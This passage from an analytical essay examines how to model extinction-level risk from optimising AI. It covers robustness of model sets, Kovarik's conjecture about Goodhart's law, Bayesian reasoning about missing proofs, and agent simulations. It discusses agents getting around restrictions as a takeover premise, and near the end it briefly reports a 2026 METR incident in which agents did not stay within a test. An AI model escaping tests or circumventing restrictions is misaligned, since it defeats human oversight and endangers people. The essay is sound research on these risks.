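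Suppose, with invented numbers, that r is 1, m is 0.5, and a and b are both 0.1. There are then 10 predators and 50 prey on average. A pesticide that lowers r to 0.8 and raises m to 0.7 changes these averages to 8 predators and 70 prey, so poisoning the prey increases their number. If we also assume that the land can support at most 200 prey, the endless cycles of the original model disappear, but the pesticide still raises prey from 50 to 70 and lowers predators from 7.5 to 5.2.

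Orzack and Sober objected that if every model in a set is false, their agreement is no evidence that the shared result is true. They concluded that the idea of robustness "lacks proper definition" (quoted in Bycroft 2010, *Going Outside the Model*). Levins answered that the models share a core and differ in their other assumptions. If the core leads to the same result under a wide range of those assumptions, the result probably comes from the core, but scientists still need evidence that the core is true. Weisberg agrees that comparing the models doesn't by itself confirm the result. *The epistemic value of independent lies* criticises a more ambitious defence, which requires the models' results to be probabilistically independent, and argues that such independence is not achievable.

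Comparing models can only test the assumptions on which they differ. Researchers have varied how a proxy goes wrong, but none of the main proxy models includes a restriction that an agent could get around, so agreement among these models can't show whether restrictions would hold.

### The conjecture about simple environments

Kovarik conjectures that Extinction-level Goodhart's law is false in every environment that is at least somewhat accurate and simple enough to analyse, though it may be true in the real world. The law would fail in these environments because a designer can change the goal to penalise every state that fits the formal description of catastrophe.

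Kovarik suggests telling the robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model to maximise whichever attribute is lowest. If a + b = 10 and true value is ln a + ln b, this leads to (5, 5), the best possible state. If people care more about a, so that true value is 4 ln a + ln b, the best state is (8, 2), worth 9.01. The robot still chooses (5, 5), worth 8.05, which is worse but not disastrous. Kovarik accepts that forgetting something people value is a real problem, but argues that people who lived inside this model and had its formal description could easily avoid it.

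Whether one easily written safe goal refutes the hypothesis depends on how we read "virtually any goal". If nine squares of the ten-square board represent extinction, 90% of rankings put an extinction square first, yet a designer can specify a safe ranking in one line. The hypothesis does well here if we count all possible goals, but badly if we ask what a designer could specify. Kovarik takes the second approach in guessing that, in the real world, extinction would follow from any non-trivial goal that humanity could specify if the whole planet made doing so its main priority for five years.

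The reasoning behind the conjecture also assumes that the designer knows everything the analyst knows. An analyst can instead specify only the probability that each outcome is safe, and prove a result about a designer who doesn't know which outcomes are safe. Marklund and colleagues do this, so their theorem is the most promising counterexample among the 2026 results. The designer can't reach the required performance unless the proxy contains enough information.

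The model arguably meets the accuracy aim, but the conjecture concerns environments that actually are somewhat accurate, and an environment where each outcome's value is independent of the others may not qualify. The theorem also differs from the hypothesis because it is about expected value falling below a threshold, which doesn't require every highly ranked outcome to kill everyone. Falling below the threshold counts as a catastrophe only because the model assumes that agents with arbitrary goals do very badly.

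The other 2026 theorems are not counterexamples to the conjecture. Cross and colleagues prove that some nearly correct proxies are catastrophic, but not that most are. Neth's conditions can show that a proxy that omits breathable air leads to disaster, but a designer who knows that air matters can include it. Until someone defines "somewhat accurate", the conjecture will be hard to settle, because its defenders could reject any counterexample as too unrealistic.

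### "Invisible to current scientific methods"

Kovarik and colleagues make the more cautious claim that, whether or not the risk is real, the processes behind it "might be invisible to current scientific methods". Rigorous theory may be too difficult, and experiments too dangerous.

Even if both are true, science has other methods. Climate scientists, for example, check general-circulation models against past observations, although nobody can solve the models exactly. Researchers can't check a model of human extinction against past cases, but they can test some of its parts. Kovarik also thinks that thought experiments, or cautious extrapolation from well-chosen real experiments, might reveal the risk. So the claim is more convincing if "invisible" means that nobody can prove the risk or safely test it as a whole.

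Kovarik also concludes that the scientific fields that build AI are not qualified to judge its dangers, because they mostly don't respect the methods that might detect those dangers. This conclusion depends on the conjecture about simple environments, or something like it. If the conclusion is right, it also applies to researchers who use those fields' usual methods to argue that AI is dangerous.

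### What a missing proof shows

Some people doubt the risk because they expect a real danger to have a rigorous argument behind it, such as a mathematical proof. How much the lack of a proof should count against the risk depends on how likely a proof would be if the danger were real.

Let P be the probability we give the risk before considering proofs, and let q be the chance that a proof would be missing if the risk were real. Suppose a proof would certainly be missing if the risk were not real. By Bayes' theorem, the probability after we learn that there is no proof is Pq / (Pq + 1 − P). If P is 20%, the results are:

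| Chance that a proof would be missing if the risk were real | Probability of the risk, given no proof |
|---|---|
| 99% | 19.8% |
| 90% | 18.4% |
| 50% | 11.1% |
| 10% | 2.4% |

If Kovarik and colleagues are right about complexity, q is close to 100% and the missing proof hardly matters. Someone who thinks a good team should have found a proof by now ought to lower their estimate considerably.

How much the lack of a proof lowers the probability of a real risk also depends on how hard people have looked. If each year of serious work had a 5% chance of finding a proof of a real risk, ten years without one would lower the probability from 20% to 13%, and thirty years would lower it to 5%. But suppose there is only a 50% chance that a proof of a real risk is within anyone's reach. Then the chance of finding no proof, even if the risk is real, never falls below 50%, and the probability of a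 real risk can't fall below 11.1% however long people search without success.

Nobody has proved that extreme optimisation is safe, either. If such a proof would be missing 99% of the time when there is no risk and always when there is one, its absence raises the probability that there is a risk from 20% to 20.2%. If the two missing proofs are independent evidence, they cancel exactly and the probability stays at 20%.

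A sceptic can reply that if nobody should expect a proof, its absence doesn't support the claim of risk either, so the 20% must have come from somewhere else. Anyone can defend a claim by adding that evidence for it couldn't be observed. If only one in a hundred claims defended this way were true, 1% would be a more reasonable starting point, and the missing proof wouldn't change it. The sceptic can add that if experts can't work out what an agent would do in a rich model, nobody should be confident in four premises stated in English.

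The sceptic is right that the lack of a test doesn't support the claim of catastrophic risk, but it doesn't support the claim that AI is safe either, so it is a reason to avoid confidence in either direction. The starting probability of catastrophe comes from informal arguments and evidence about weaker systems, which the sceptic has to answer separately. Even someone who doubts the risk can check the explanation for the missing proof by working out how much each condition adds to a model's complexity. Parts of the argument can also be tested, including how well a learned proxy withstands moderate optimisation.

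### Splitting the argument into parts

Modelling each part of the argument separately, as Kovarik and colleagues suggest, can ease the trade-off. Levins likewise thought that a satisfactory theory is usually a cluster of models. Some of these models can be nested, so that one explains a quantity that another takes as given.

For AI, an image classifier could show how well a learned concept withstands optimisation (premise A1), and a model like the Bit Universe could show which goals reward an agent for taking things apart (A2). Other models could cover people's dependence on their surroundings (A3) and ways around restrictions (A4). No single model would need to meet all the conditions.

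The results are hard to combine. Suppose separate models show that each of four premises is true in 80% of cases. If the premises are independent, all four are true together in 41% of cases. If they always fail together, the figure is 80%, and if no two ever fail in the same case, it is 20%. We can't determine which figure is right from the separate models.

Kovarik and colleagues give a reason to expect A1 and A4 to be connected, since specifying a restriction with no loopholes is hard in much the same way as specifying a goal. If both premises tend to be true in the same cases, multiplying their probabilities underestimates the probability that both are true.

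Results also lose information as they pass from one model to the next. Levins noted that when a single quantity summarises many causes, nobody can recover the causes from it. For example, a model of A1 might give a goal's accuracy as 99%. Whether a powerful agent spares people could depend on whether the goal gives their survival even a tiny weight, which can't be determined from the accuracy figure.

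One false premise is enough to refute the argument, but the model used to refute it must account for the other premises. For example, a lock might hold against an agent with 10 units of energy, but in the model of resources the agent would have gathered 10,000.

### Proving results for whole classes of environments

Theorems about whole classes of environments, such as those Turner and colleagues proved, avoid this problem if the class includes environments where all the processes interact.

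The modeller then has to show that the real world belongs to the class. This is sometimes fairly easy. For example, we can check that a proxy omits breathable air without predicting what the agent will do. It is harder to show that a proxy is within 3 points of the true objective for every possible policy, because that is close to the question in dispute.

As we would expect from Levins's work, such theorems also tend to be less precise. They show that something happens eventually, or for at least half of a set of goals. This suits the limit version better than the quantitative version, which requires knowing how much optimisation is dangerous in a particular world. A theorem can give exact numbers for a wide class if it makes strong assumptions, but fewer real situations will satisfy those assumptions.

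### Simulating worlds that nobody can solve

Researchers can also put agents into an environment that nobody can solve mathematically and see what happens. Language models make this easier because they can control characters who respond flexibly to what an agent does, as in the simulated town of Smallville.

Some more recent work, including *CodeClash* (2025) and the 2026 study by Kumar and colleagues, uses language models to write programs for the game Core War. The programs, not the language models, are the agents in the game.

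| Condition | Smallville | Core War with programs by language models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy aim (NC0) | No, as a model of AI risk | No, as a model of AI risk |
| Non-primitive concepts (NC1) | Partly | No |
| Alterable environment (NC2) | No | Yes |
| Extinction outcome (NC3) | No | No |
| Fallible restrictions (NC4) | Yes, the characters react flexibly | Yes, the programs can copy themselves |
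| Formal solvability (FS) | No | No |

Smallville partly meets NC1 because its inhabitants can use ordinary language to discuss what they want, whereas the rules of Core War define winning exactly. A world that combined the best features of both would be a much better test. It would need surroundings that can be destroyed, characters who can die, objects that wear out, and rules hidden from the agent's designer.

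Even that world would give limited evidence. If none of 1,000 independent runs ended in extinction, we could be 95% confident that the chance of extinction per run was below about 0.3%, but only for those agents, with those goals, in that world. A stronger agent might find a strategy that the others had missed. A run that did end in extinction would be more informative, because it would show that an agent of known ability can cause extinction and that the goal rewards it for doing so. Showing that the best strategy causes extinction would still require a proof that no harmless strategy scores higher.

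If the agents are language models, their earlier training also affects the result. An agent might spare the characters because its developers trained it to be helpful, or kill them because it treats the world as a game. A language model playing a character may also be easier or harder to persuade than a real person.

More powerful agents would make the test more relevant to the limit version. But a simulation runs on a real computer with real operators, and the incident that METR reported in 2026 shows that agents don't always stay within a test. If researchers kept making the agents more powerful to approach extreme optimisation, they would eventually be running the dangerous experiment that the simulation was meant to replace.
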